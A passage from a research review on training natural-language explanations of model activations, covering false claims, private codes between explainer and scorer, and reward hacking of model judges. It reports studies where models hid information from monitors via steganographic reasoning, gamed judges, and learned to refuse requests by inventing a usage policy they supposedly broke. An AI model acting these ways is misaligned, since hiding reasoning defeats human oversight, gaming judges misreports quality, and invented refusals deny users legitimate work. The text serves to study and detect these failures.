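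Results on every evaluation improved sharply in the first 100 iterations. After that, the reconstruction reward kept rising, but only some of the results kept improving. The descriptions got better at revealing a secret word that a model had learned to hide, and at naming a concept that the researchers had injected into the activations. They got worse at revealing a book's period and at naming the technique behind an answer to a mathematics problem. Results for bloggers' ages and for a test on misleading hints stayed about the same.

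Bazzani and Mossing suggest three possible causes when useful information fails to appear in the descriptions:

- **The activation may not contain it.** The hint test asks whether a misleading mark next to a wrong option caused the model's mistake, which depends on what the model would have done without the mark. *Would this change your answer?* also found that several tools for reading activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting how a model would respond to an altered prompt.
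- **The activation may contain it, but the reward doesn't favour it.** A book's period may contribute little to reconstruction. As the explainer finds more useful things to say, they can crowd the period out.
- **The reward may favour it, but the explainer hasn't learned to report it yet.** The secret-word and injected-concept tests fit this case, because their results kept improving for most of the training.

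The second cause is the most troubling, because further training would make the problem worse. It also best fits the results for book periods and mathematics, since the explainer reported this information better earlier in the same runs. Denamganaï describes a similar result by Anurin, who found that training on released open-model autoencoders raised the variance explained, while the descriptions' success at revealing implanted behaviours fell or fluctuated. Developers who choose the checkpoint with the highest score could therefore pick a worse auditing tool than an earlier checkpoint.

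### Why the studies disagree about truth

The studies all show that explanations can score high while making many false claims, but their results differ on whether training makes the claims less true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for the Claude autoencoders, while the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Bazzani and Mossing found that every evaluation improved early on, which apparently includes the accuracy of claims, since they measured that too.

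Part of the difference could come from a change in the mix of claims. At Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on each kind of claim, 44% of claims are true if half are about themes and half are about details. If training shifts the mix to one fifth themes and four fifths details, only 32% are true, even though the explainer is as accurate as before on each kind. The Joseon kings arithmetic is a reason to expect such a shift, since it shows that a specific guess can score better than a safe generality. We can't tell from overall accuracy alone whether the mix has shifted or the explainer has lost knowledge.

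Some of the drop in plausible claims may also reflect how the judge scored worse writing. In the Qwen2.5-7B study, the judge was instructed to give nonsensical claims a score of zero. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that writing quality declines with training, and the trained Qwen explainer produced misspellings and broken phrases.

The models and training also differed. *Some observations about NLA explanations* suggests that Claude explainers write better descriptions because the underlying models are more capable, and perhaps because Anthropic trained them with a different algorithm. Bazzani and Mossing's model was closer in size to Qwen2.5-7B, but they used 100,000 documents for the warm start, five times as many as Zhang and Turner. We can't tell from these studies which difference matters most.

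The evidence that training fails to remove false claims is stronger than the evidence that it adds them. The failure to remove them appears in both the Claude and the Qwen2.5-7B experiments, and the false-start run shows that training creates little pressure to correct them. The evidence that training adds false claims comes mainly from one small model and one judge.

### Rewarding true claims directly

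If the score barely depends on whether the descriptions are true, a second reward might make them more accurate without lowering the score much. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* tried a simple version that rewarded the share of names and numbers in a description that also appeared in the source text. Over 800 further training steps, this share rose from 12.4% to 41.7%, while variance explained hardly changed (0.413 to 0.419).

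Ten language models also compared the descriptions from before and after each kind of training. When the reward was reconstruction alone, they chose the later version only 54.5% of the time, even though variance explained had risen from 0.185 to 0.413. With the added reward, they chose it 83.6% of the time. This result and the false-start experiment suggest that descriptions can become much more or much less accurate with little change in the score.

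Exact matching is easy to exploit. An explainer can raise the share of names that match by copying names from the source or by leaving out any name it isn't sure of. Copying makes the claims true, but an auditor who already has the source text learns nothing new from them.

Bazzani and Mossing instead used a judge model to penalise false claims, and found that the timing of the penalty mattered. When they applied it throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer false claims, mainly because they became vague. For an announcement about Korean classes at Cornell, the ordinary explainer wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The explainer trained with the penalty mentioned only an academic event involving Korean language or culture, probably at a university.

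They then tried adding the judge's reward only for a final 50 iterations, after the usual 500. Claude Opus 4.8 read the source text and four possible continuations, and gave each description an accuracy score s from 1 to 9. The total reward was

reconstruction reward + β(s − 5)/4

with β set so that the judge accounted for about half of the variation in reward. The judge's instructions gave almost no credit for vague statements, even true ones. Claims became substantially more accurate, and a separate rating of vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The descriptions became less sensitive to injected concepts, but the researchers saw no other meaningful loss. The short phase may work because the explainer has already learned to write specific descriptions and has little time to unlearn it.

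Neither reward depends on whether claims about the model itself are true. The judge is instructed to give no credit or penalty for claims about the model's inner state, because it can't verify them. More accurate claims about the text might make these other claims more reliable too, but there is little sign of this in the available results. Results on the hint test, which concerns what influenced the model's own answer, didn't improve substantially with any of Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the method.

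## Do private codes form between explainer and scorer?

A judge that checks the claims in a description evaluates only their meaning, but the scorer may be using other features of the text. Writers can make many choices that don't affect the meaning. If a description involves 30 independent choices between two equivalent wordings, it has about a billion versions that mean the same thing to a human reader. A scorer that learned to distinguish them could get up to 30 bits of information that the human doesn't.

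The reconstruction objective rewards the explainer for using those bits. The Claude descriptions left 20–40% of the variance unexplained, so the score could still rise. A scorer trained alongside the explainer can learn to read such a code, as in the semicolon example.

The KL penalty only weakly discourages a code. Bazzani and Mossing gave the penalty a weight of 0.01 and standardised the rewards within each group of eight descriptions. Suppose the reference model would pick either of two phrasings with equal probability, and the explainer learns to choose between them based on the activation. This adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the divergence, for a penalty of about 0.007. The gain outweighs the penalty if the code raises the score by more than 0.7% of the group's standard deviation. The difficulty of finding a code probably does more to prevent one than the penalty does, since such a small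 gain is hard to detect when the eight descriptions also differ in many other ways.

### A map that contained a photograph

Researchers first saw this failure clearly in images. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a method that trains two networks together. One turns aerial photographs into maps, and the other turns maps into aerial photographs. Two further networks penalise output that doesn't look like a real map or photograph. If F is the first network and G the second, training also penalises the difference between a photograph x and its reconstruction:

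‖G(F(x)) − x‖

F was meant to make the photograph's content visible in the map. After F and G were trained on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, G's reconstructions were nearly identical to the original photographs, but they included details that the maps didn't visibly show. In one case, G restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof from a part of the map that looked solid grey.

F had added the missing details to the map as a faint, fine-grained signal. Chu and colleagues showed this by damaging the maps. Fine-grained noise of about 1% of the brightness range, too faint to see, changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. JPEG compression destroyed the signal. Smoother noise, which alters the coarse shapes that people recognise as a map, had little effect on the reconstruction.

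They attribute the result to a mismatch between the two kinds of image. Many photographs correspond to the same map, because a map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of a tree. A photograph therefore can't be reconstructed exactly from a map unless the map contains extra information. An activation and a readable description of it may be mismatched in the same way.

The penalty on unrealistic maps didn't prevent the code, because the signal was too faint to make the maps look wrong. The researchers could also make G produce almost any photograph they chose by slightly altering an unrelated map, and the alteration needed became smaller as training went on. They describe this as G cooperating with the first network.

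A code should be harder to learn in text than in images. The image network could change every pixel by a tiny amount, and the gradient of the error, passed back through G, gave the direction of each change. An autoencoder's explainer has to choose whole words, and it gets a single score for the whole description. But the scorer also learns from the explainer's output, so it could learn to read a code, as G did.

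### Restricting the explainer and its reader

*The Explanation Game* (2020) includes precautions against a private code. In its game, an explainer picks words, and a layperson must guess a classifier's prediction from them. In one version the two learn together, and the paper warns that they could learn a "trivial protocol" that succeeds without explaining anything.

To prevent this, the researchers barred the explainer from using stopwords, common words such as "the" that carry little meaning by themselves. They also reduced how often it saw the classifier's prediction, reaching 20% of the time by the end of training. An explainer that usually doesn't know the prediction can't simply signal it. They used a simple linear model as the layperson because a more powerful one might succeed even with bad explanations. The paper reports strong results with human readers on text classification for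 explainers trained this way.

These restrictions are hard to apply to an autoencoder. Prose needs stopwords, the explainer has to see the activation to describe it, and a linear model couldn't interpret the description. Developers instead start from readable text and test afterwards whether a private code has formed.

### Rewriting the text and scoring it again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a test that works on the same principle as compressing the maps. It removes features that shouldn't matter to a reader and measures whether the scorer relied on them.

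1. The researchers record the fraction of variance explained with the original description.
2. They rewrite the description so that its meaning survives but its wording, order or language changes.
3. The same scorer, with no further training, rebuilds the activation from the rewritten text.
4. They subtract the new score from the old one. A large drop suggests that the scorer relied on something other than the meaning.
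5. They repeat this at different stages of training. If a code is developing, the drop should grow.

Paraphrasing the Claude descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French each lowered the score only slightly, and the drops didn't grow during training. Translation replaces nearly every word, so it would have caused a much larger drop if the descriptions had relied on a code tied to particular English words.

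Two other rewrites lowered the score substantially, and the drop may have grown late in training. One condensed the description to two or three sentences, and the other made it coherent by removing contradictory claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't count this as clear evidence of a code, since both rewrites remove information. That is fair for the summaries, but the coherence rewrite is harder to dismiss because it suggests that the scorer uses contradictory claims. If a description names two different kings, a scorer can use both names to rebuild an activation somewhere between them, while a human reader would probably conclude that at least one claim is wrong. The words have their ordinary meaning, so this isn't a private code, but the scorer still gets more information from them than the reader does.

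The closest thing to a private code in this research appeared in the early runs without a warm start, when the text became garbled while the fraction of variance explained rose. The scorer was evidently getting information from text that meant nothing to a person. The explainer began as a plain copy of the model under study, which had never received one of its own middle-layer activations in place of a word, so its first descriptions were nonsense. Šekrst and Geld credit the warm start and the KL penalty, rather than the objective, with keeping the later descriptions in fluent English.

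The finished runs therefore show that explanations that start out readable can stay readable through fairly short training runs. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, joint training took a day and a half on 16 GPUs and raised the fraction of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71.

### What a rewrite can miss

A code can also survive rewriting. Anwar and colleagues tested this in their paper on steganography, the hiding of information in ordinary-looking content. They trained a model to write summaries of loan applications that secretly indicated the right decision, and to recover the decision from the summaries. They built six versions, with the code in the summary's formatting, wording or meaning. Before any rewriting, the model recovered the decision every time. The table shows its accuracy after a mild paraphrase and an aggressive one; chance is 50% for both.

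| Location of the code | After mild paraphrase | After aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 95–100% |

The last row is unavoidable, because a paraphrase that preserves the meaning also preserves whatever the meaning signals. The aggressive paraphrase worked better on the other codes, but a judge model found that it changed facts in 16% of the summaries, compared with 3% for the mild one. In one case, it turned a year's expenses into a month's. A lower score after the aggressive paraphrase may therefore be due only to such errors.

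The small drops for the Claude descriptions are therefore good evidence against a code in their layout or exact wording, but only weak evidence against a code in their choice of topics and details. The autoencoder that started from false descriptions might have a code of the second kind, which a faithful paraphrase would preserve along with the false claims.

The same weakness affects a related test for reasoning traces, which Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6. The company collected correct traces from the trained model, paraphrased them, and trained one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the originals contained a useful code, the first copy should do better. But Anwar and colleagues point out that the copies will also perform equally well if the paraphrasing failed to remove the code or if neither copy learned to use it.

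A description can also pass on information openly, by quoting the source text instead of describing it. Bazzani and Mossing trained a variant whose explainer received activations from 12 consecutive tokens and whose scorer had to rebuild the last activation. Its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A separate scorer given only the last 12 tokens of the source reached 0.64, while the full variant reached about 0.8. So quotation alone could account for most of the score, although a quotation doesn't tell a reader how the model interpreted the text. The variant did no worse on the auditing tests at the end of training, so the researchers don't currently consider the quoting a major problem.

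### Comparing a reader who knows the code with one who doesn't

Anwar and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on rewriting. It compares two readers of similar ability, a *receiver* that knows the code and a *sentinel* that doesn't. Both attempt the same task with and without the text. Let U be the best average result a reader can achieve, such as its accuracy. Then

benefit to a reader = U(with the text) − U(without the text)

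*steganographic gap* = benefit to the receiver − benefit to the sentinel

The normalised gap is the gap divided by the receiver's benefit, and it gives the share of the useful information that only the receiver can use. If the text raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 60%, the gap is 30 percentage points and the normalised gap is 30/40, or 0.75.

On a task that required tracking coin flips, the normalised gap was about zero when the receiver and the sentinel were the same model, and 0.92 when the receiver had learned a code and the sentinel had trained on the task without one. Giving a sentinel more time to reason narrowed the gap, because it worked out the code more often. The measure also detected all six codes in the loan summaries, including the two that paraphrasing couldn't remove.

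The result depends heavily on the choice of sentinel. Suppose a clear text raises a strong receiver's accuracy from 60% to 90% and a weak sentinel's from 30% to 80%. The gap, the receiver's gain minus the sentinel's, is −20 points because the sentinel had more room to improve, which could hide a small code. A sentinel that is bad at using ordinary text can make the gap positive even when there is no code. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several sentinels and treating a gap that persists with capable ones as stronger evidence.

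The gap also depends on the task. With one set of encoded traces, it was near zero when readers predicted the answer to a mathematics problem, but large when they judged whether the trace mentioned being evaluated. An auditor who tests readers only on the first task would miss the code. This seriously limits oversight, because auditors often don't know in advance what a model might be hiding.

For an autoencoder, the natural task is reconstruction. The gap is the difference in variance explained between the scorer that trained with the explainer and an equally capable scorer that didn't. Their baselines cancel because, without a description, both can only guess the mean activation. Dingeto separates these two scores in the same way when auditing explanations. The independent scorer has to learn from other texts, because training it on the explainer's descriptions could teach it the private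 code.

### From an open code to a private one

The steganographic gap also distinguishes private codes from open ones. In another loan experiment, Anwar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to summarise an application and then decide the case from its summary. The correct decision depended on the applicant's nationality, but the model lost reward for mentioning nationality explicitly. The legitimate financial rule would have been right 70% of the time, but the model was right about 90% of the time, so its summaries evidently conveyed the decision in some other way.

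The original model, which hadn't been through this training, predicted the decision from the summaries with 88% accuracy, the same as the trained model, so there was no positive gap. Reinforcement learning had found a signal that any capable reader could pick up, probably because the model already associated it with good or bad outcomes.

An open code may not last. Anwar and colleagues note that Farquhar and colleagues, in an earlier study of the same task, also found an open code at first. After many more training steps, the model switched to a private code that gave it an advantage over the original model. This is the best evidence in these studies that a short run without a private code doesn't guarantee that a longer run will stay free of one. Farquhar and colleagues didn't use an information score, so their study doesn't show how soon such a score would cause the switch.

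### A code that got the highest information score

In the appendix to their paper on reasoning traces, Anwar and colleagues tested whether their information reward prevents private codes. They gave Qwen2.5-3B simple equations that it could solve only by writing out its reasoning. A monitor read each trace and predicted whether the final answer would be right. They rewarded the model for answering correctly and for making the monitor expect a wrong answer, which gave it a direct incentive to write reasoning that only it could use.

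Without the information reward, the model's traces became less complete. The monitor rejected nearly all of them, and accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 60%. The researchers then added the information reward in five runs, with three different outcomes:

- In one run, the model stopped trying to mislead the monitor. It solved almost every equation, and its traces grew to about 400 tokens and became easy to follow.
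- In three runs, the traces were more complete than without the information reward but still misled the monitor much of the time. The researchers describe these as partly coded.
- In one run, the model developed a full private code. The monitor rejected nearly all its traces, and its accuracy on the equations collapsed.

The fully coded run had the least readable reasoning and the worst answers of the five, but by far the highest information estimate, so a developer choosing by that estimate would have picked it. The reward depends only on the model's own probabilities, so the code didn't lower the estimate. The collapse in accuracy didn't lower it either, because a trace can predict a wrong answer as well as a right one.

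One run in five is an unreliable estimate of how often codes form, because the coded run used a different monitor prompt from the others and the researchers excluded runs that broke the required format. With that same prompt, the larger Qwen2.5-7B became almost fully transparent under the information reward. The incentive to mislead the monitor was also unusually direct. In the paper's main experiments, where an honest solution could earn every reward, the traces stayed legible and the researchers found no general tendency towards private codes.

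Current models may also lack the skill for coded reasoning. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, found that models learn to hide messages far more readily than reasoning. This is more reassuring about reasoning traces than about descriptions of labels or activations, because an explainer that already has the target only needs to hide a message.

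Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't discourage private codes. They suggest computing it with another model's probabilities, such as the monitor's, because a trace that this model can't decode would then score poorly. They didn't test this and expect it to make estimation and training harder. Their later work on repairing traces limits changes to which outputs follow a given trace, which should also make a new code harder to adopt. But that limit wouldn't discourage a code that the model already uses before the repair, whereas a separate scorer could still give traces in that code a low score.

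## Are information scores harder to game than a model's direct verdict?

A language model is more commonly used as a scorer by asking it for a verdict, such as whether an answer is correct or how good it is from 0 to 9, than by computing an information score. A confident tone, polish and length can raise a verdict directly, but they raise a likelihood gain only if they make the target more probable. Experiments with fixed changes to a text mostly support this reasoning. It is much less clear whether information scores remain harder to game during training, when the explainer can search for weaknesses.

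### Explanations written for a reward model

In preference training, the verdict usually comes from a reward model. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) built two settings in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could get a higher reward by using forbidden information without mentioning it. In Math Book, the prompt included the problem's solution and told the model not to use it. In BiasQA, the model had to choose "his" or "her" for a sentence that mentioned a profession, and was told not to rely on stereotypes.

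They first sampled 16 responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. This raised the share of stereotypical answers in BiasQA to 73.1%, from 56.9% with a single response. The gap between prompts with and without the profession grew from 7.9 to 23.1 percentage points, while the share of responses that admitted using it rose only from 22.9% to 32.6%. In Math Book, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 93.3% and admissions fell from 2.2% to 1.2%. But the advantage from having the solution shrank slightly, from 17.0 to 15.1 points, so most of the accuracy gain came from picking better answers.

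They then trained the model to prefer the highest-reward of ten responses to the lowest-reward one. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the answer matched the forbidden information and changed when they removed that information, but the explanation did not admit using it.

To reduce the problem, they gave the reward model evidence of what had caused the answer. They ran each prompt again without the forbidden information. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response saying it had used that information, before the reward model scored it. A narrower version added the sentence only when the forbidden information had led to the correct or stereotypical answer. The table gives the share of unfaithful explanations, by majority over 16 samples.

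| Setting and reward model | Before training | Ordinary reward | Admission added if the answer changed | Narrower version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math Book, 8B | 27.6% | 35.8% | 33.5% | 29.9% |
| Math Book, 27B | 27.6% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 34.3% |
| BiasQA, 8B | 12.7% | 12.4% | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| BiasQA, 27B | 12.7% | 26.0% | 11.1% | 15.2% |

The added sentence helped in every row, but Math Book explanations were still less faithful than before training. When the model gave its single most likely response, the sentence made the 27B reward model's Math Book results slightly worse.

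A likelihood gain computed from the same responses would miss the same problem, because a derivation that hides its use of the solution still makes the correct answer probable. The fix worked because it added a fact that the researchers could learn only by changing the prompt.

### Padding, rephrasing and missing content

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) scores a review of a scientific paper by how well it helps a language model predict another reviewer's review. The metric, GEM, measures how much the first review raises the likelihood of the other, after GPT-4o has rewritten both in a standard style. A variant, GEM-S, gives the model the paper's abstract when measuring the likelihood both with and without the first review, so a review gets little credit for repeating the abstract. Xu and colleagues altered human reviews of 300 papers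 and compared the resulting changes in score with the changes in a GPT-4o rater's scores, both in standard deviations.

| Change to the review | GPT-4o rating | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Delete, then have GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Substitute a review written from the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Rephrase with GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
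| Rephrase with Llama 3.1 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Add meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The rater rated a review by a model that had never seen the paper higher than one by a person who had read it. But it was more sensitive than GEM to deleted sentences, and its scores matched an instructor's grades slightly better on a set of student reviews. Some of GEM's resistance to gaming may come from its rewriting step, which can remove padding and style before scoring. A rater given the same rewritten text might also be harder to game.

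Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, need no token probabilities. They show a model two responses and ask whether both come from the same source. The score is

share of true pairs recognised + share of mismatched pairs rejected − 1

which is a lower bound on an information measure based on total variation distance. It is 0 if the model can only guess and 1 if it never errs. GPT-4o-mini answered this question and also served as the quality rater, so the two methods differed in the question rather than the model.

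Researchers applied four surface changes to summaries of Reddit posts: flipped letter case, inserted tags, padding and inserted markers. They then measured how reliably each method ranked pairs of faithful summaries above pairs with one misleading or lazy summary, where 0.5 is chance. The same-source question scored 0.77 before the changes and between 0.71 and 0.76 after them. The rater, even with access to the source, scored 0.66 before and between 0.54 and 0.67 after.

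Here the information score's ranking stayed the same, but its values changed. All four changes raised the same-source score by 0.03 to 0.11, and none raised the rating. The tags and markers were short codes derived from the source, so two summaries of the same post could match because they shared a code.

The same-source question also did badly at detecting some false content, because two reviews can clearly be about the same paper even if one of them is wrong about it. Peer reviews that distorted a paper's results scored 0.893, compared with 0.901 for faithful reviews. The rater with access to the source separated them more clearly, giving distorted reviews 0.565 and faithful ones 0.698.

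The broadest comparison is *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which covers peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. The raters could compare each text with a reference, and the information scores were also computed with one. A scorer failed a manipulation test if its score rose significantly, and a degradation test if its score didn't fall significantly.

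| Scorer | Failed manipulation tests (of 30) | Failed degradation tests (of 37) | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rating models | 18–26 | 4–10 | 0.21–0.63 |
| GEM | 7 | 5 | 0.11–0.48 |
| Same-source question, whole text | 0 | 15 | 0.04–0.29 |
| Same-source score, claim by claim | 0 | 3 | 0.20–0.47 |

The whole-text information score failed none of the 30 manipulation tests, but this is weak evidence because a scorer that gave every text the same number would also pass them all, and the whole-text score failed 15 tests on degraded texts. The claim-by-claim version is more convincing. It splits the reference into single claims, asks a model whether the text supports each one, and subtracts the support for claims from an unrelated reference. Generic content supports both sets of claims about equally, so it doesn't raise the score. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 of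 the manipulation tests when it rated texts directly, but the information score built on it resisted them.

GEM's results show that how hard a score appears to game depends on which manipulations researchers try. Rephrasing a review didn't raise its GEM score in the 2024 experiment, but in 2026 a single new prompt, which also let the rewriting model reorganise the review, raised it slightly, by 0.07 standard deviations.

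### What the guarantees assume

The theory behind these scores starts from the data-processing inequality. If someone alters a text without any further access to the target, the text's true information about the target can't increase. Suppose the estimated score is within ε of the true information for every possible alteration. Then

score after ≤ information after + ε ≤ information before + ε ≤ score before + 2ε

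so no alteration can raise the average score by more than 2ε. Xu, Lu and colleagues call the assumption strong, because the estimate must be accurate even on manipulated text unlike anything the model has seen. The guarantee for GEM similarly requires the language model's predictions to be close to the true probabilities for every review. Training puts pressure on exactly this assumption, because it reinforces texts whose scores are too high.

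The inequality also doesn't cover an explainer that has seen the target, such as one that receives the answer or the activation. Such an explainer can add information about the target, and it can add all of it by stating only the label. Robertson and Koyejo exclude a related strategy, in which a writer adds source-specific details to increase the overlap with other responses, whether or not the details help a reader.

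They also extend McAllester and Stratos's limit on how much information a sample can certify to measures other than Shannon information. For N pairs and a chosen constant k, the ceilings are:

- Shannon information: ln(2kN²) nats
- Total variation information: 1 − 1/(2kN²)

With 100 pairs and k = 20, the Shannon ceiling is 12.9 nats, however much information the texts share. The total variation ceiling is almost 1, which is the maximum value of that measure. A bounded score also limits how much one manipulated text can inflate an average, but that text can still rank above one that wasn't manipulated.

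*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a related score as a training reward. The method is peer prediction, which rewards a report for helping to predict someone else's report. The paper proves that honest reporting is optimal if all participants share prior beliefs, but calls that assumption unrealistic.

### What training does to a verdict

The standard experiment on over-optimised verdicts is older than the information rewards. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgment. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

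best of n samples: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/2β for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, best-of-n peaks at a divergence of 4 nats and loses its whole gain by 16. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, so it worked like stopping early.

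Later work has refined this picture in three ways. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how high the peak can be. With M preference comparisons and a divergence budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

They tested the part of the law that depends on data, using a 70B gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. In these tests, √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, accounted for 95–99% of the variation in the peak, though log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. They selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a model. If the law holds, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √log M by only 40%, so more data allows only slightly more optimisation.

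Wang (2026) found in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* that the true score may never rise. Wang trained small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems, using a frozen judge's calibrated "Yes" as the reward. The judge saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer. The table shows the 0.5B model's results on new problems before training and after 150 steps.

| Judge | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
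|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Rewarding true correctness didn't measurably improve this model either, so its failure to improve isn't due to the judge, but the large drops are hard to explain without blaming the judge. A 1.5B model gained 5 points when trained on the true reward and showed no detectable gain when trained on the judges' rewards. Judges that were better at telling right from wrong answers before training were generally gamed less severely.

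The most troubling retest is *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Judges that gave a score without reasoning first produced the familiar rise and fall in gold scores. Judges that reasoned first led to models with high gold scores, but the models got them by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that it supposedly broke, and declaring their refusal appropriate. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained this way beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training.

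An invented policy wouldn't help a scorer predict a reference answer, so this trick shouldn't increase a likelihood gain. In experiments by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, rewards based on a reference answer's probability also matched an answer checker. But Wang's judges had no reference answer, and that may matter more than the kind of question they answered. The VeriFree experiment is the closest to a fair comparison, and there the reference answer's probability worked only slightly better as a reward than a model's verdict.

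Training can also defeat information scores. It produced repetitive restaurant explanations in Zhao and colleagues' study and a private code in Anwar and colleagues' study. Information scores have resisted fixed manipulations better than direct verdicts have, but nobody has shown that they resist training better when both scorers use the same model and the same reference.

### Scoring with models that took no part

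A direct test is to let scorers that had no influence on the training read the trained explanations:

1. Collect explanations from before training and from several points during it, for inputs outside the training set.
2. Compute the likelihood gain with the training scorer and with frozen models from other families. Retrained copies of the same model are too similar, since the exploits that Hsia and colleagues found usually carried over between them.
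3. Divide the rise on the unseen scorers by the rise on the training scorer. If the training scorer's average gain goes up by 0.5 bits and the others' by 0.4, most of the improvement is available to other readers. If theirs goes up by 0.02, the explainer has probably found a private code or a quirk of its scorer.
4. Ask people to predict the target from the same explanations, and to predict the model's answers to altered inputs.

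No published study appears to have done all of this for explanations trained on an information score. The closest is the DeepSeek experiment in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, where two monitors not used in training became better at predicting unsafe responses. The experiment tested a safety property instead of the reward's target and had no human readers.

Several studies have tested how well ordinary reasoning traces, not trained on an information score, transfer between models. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Llama's reasoning improved a judge's predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by 18.2, so most of the useful content was about the task and a smaller part was specific to Llama. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) reports that models given another model's complete trace come close to that model's accuracy. *Do explanations generalize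 across large reasoning models?* (2026) separately counts how often a borrowed trace corrects a wrong answer and how often it spoils a right one, which an average gain would hide. If ordinary traces transfer this well, a sharp drop in transfer after training on an information score would be a clear warning of gaming.

Good transfer between scorers would be weaker evidence against gaming, because a leaked label helps every scorer and the invented policies deceived judges from several model families. People would notice either problem immediately, but they can't tell whether a plausible claim about an activation is true just by reading it.
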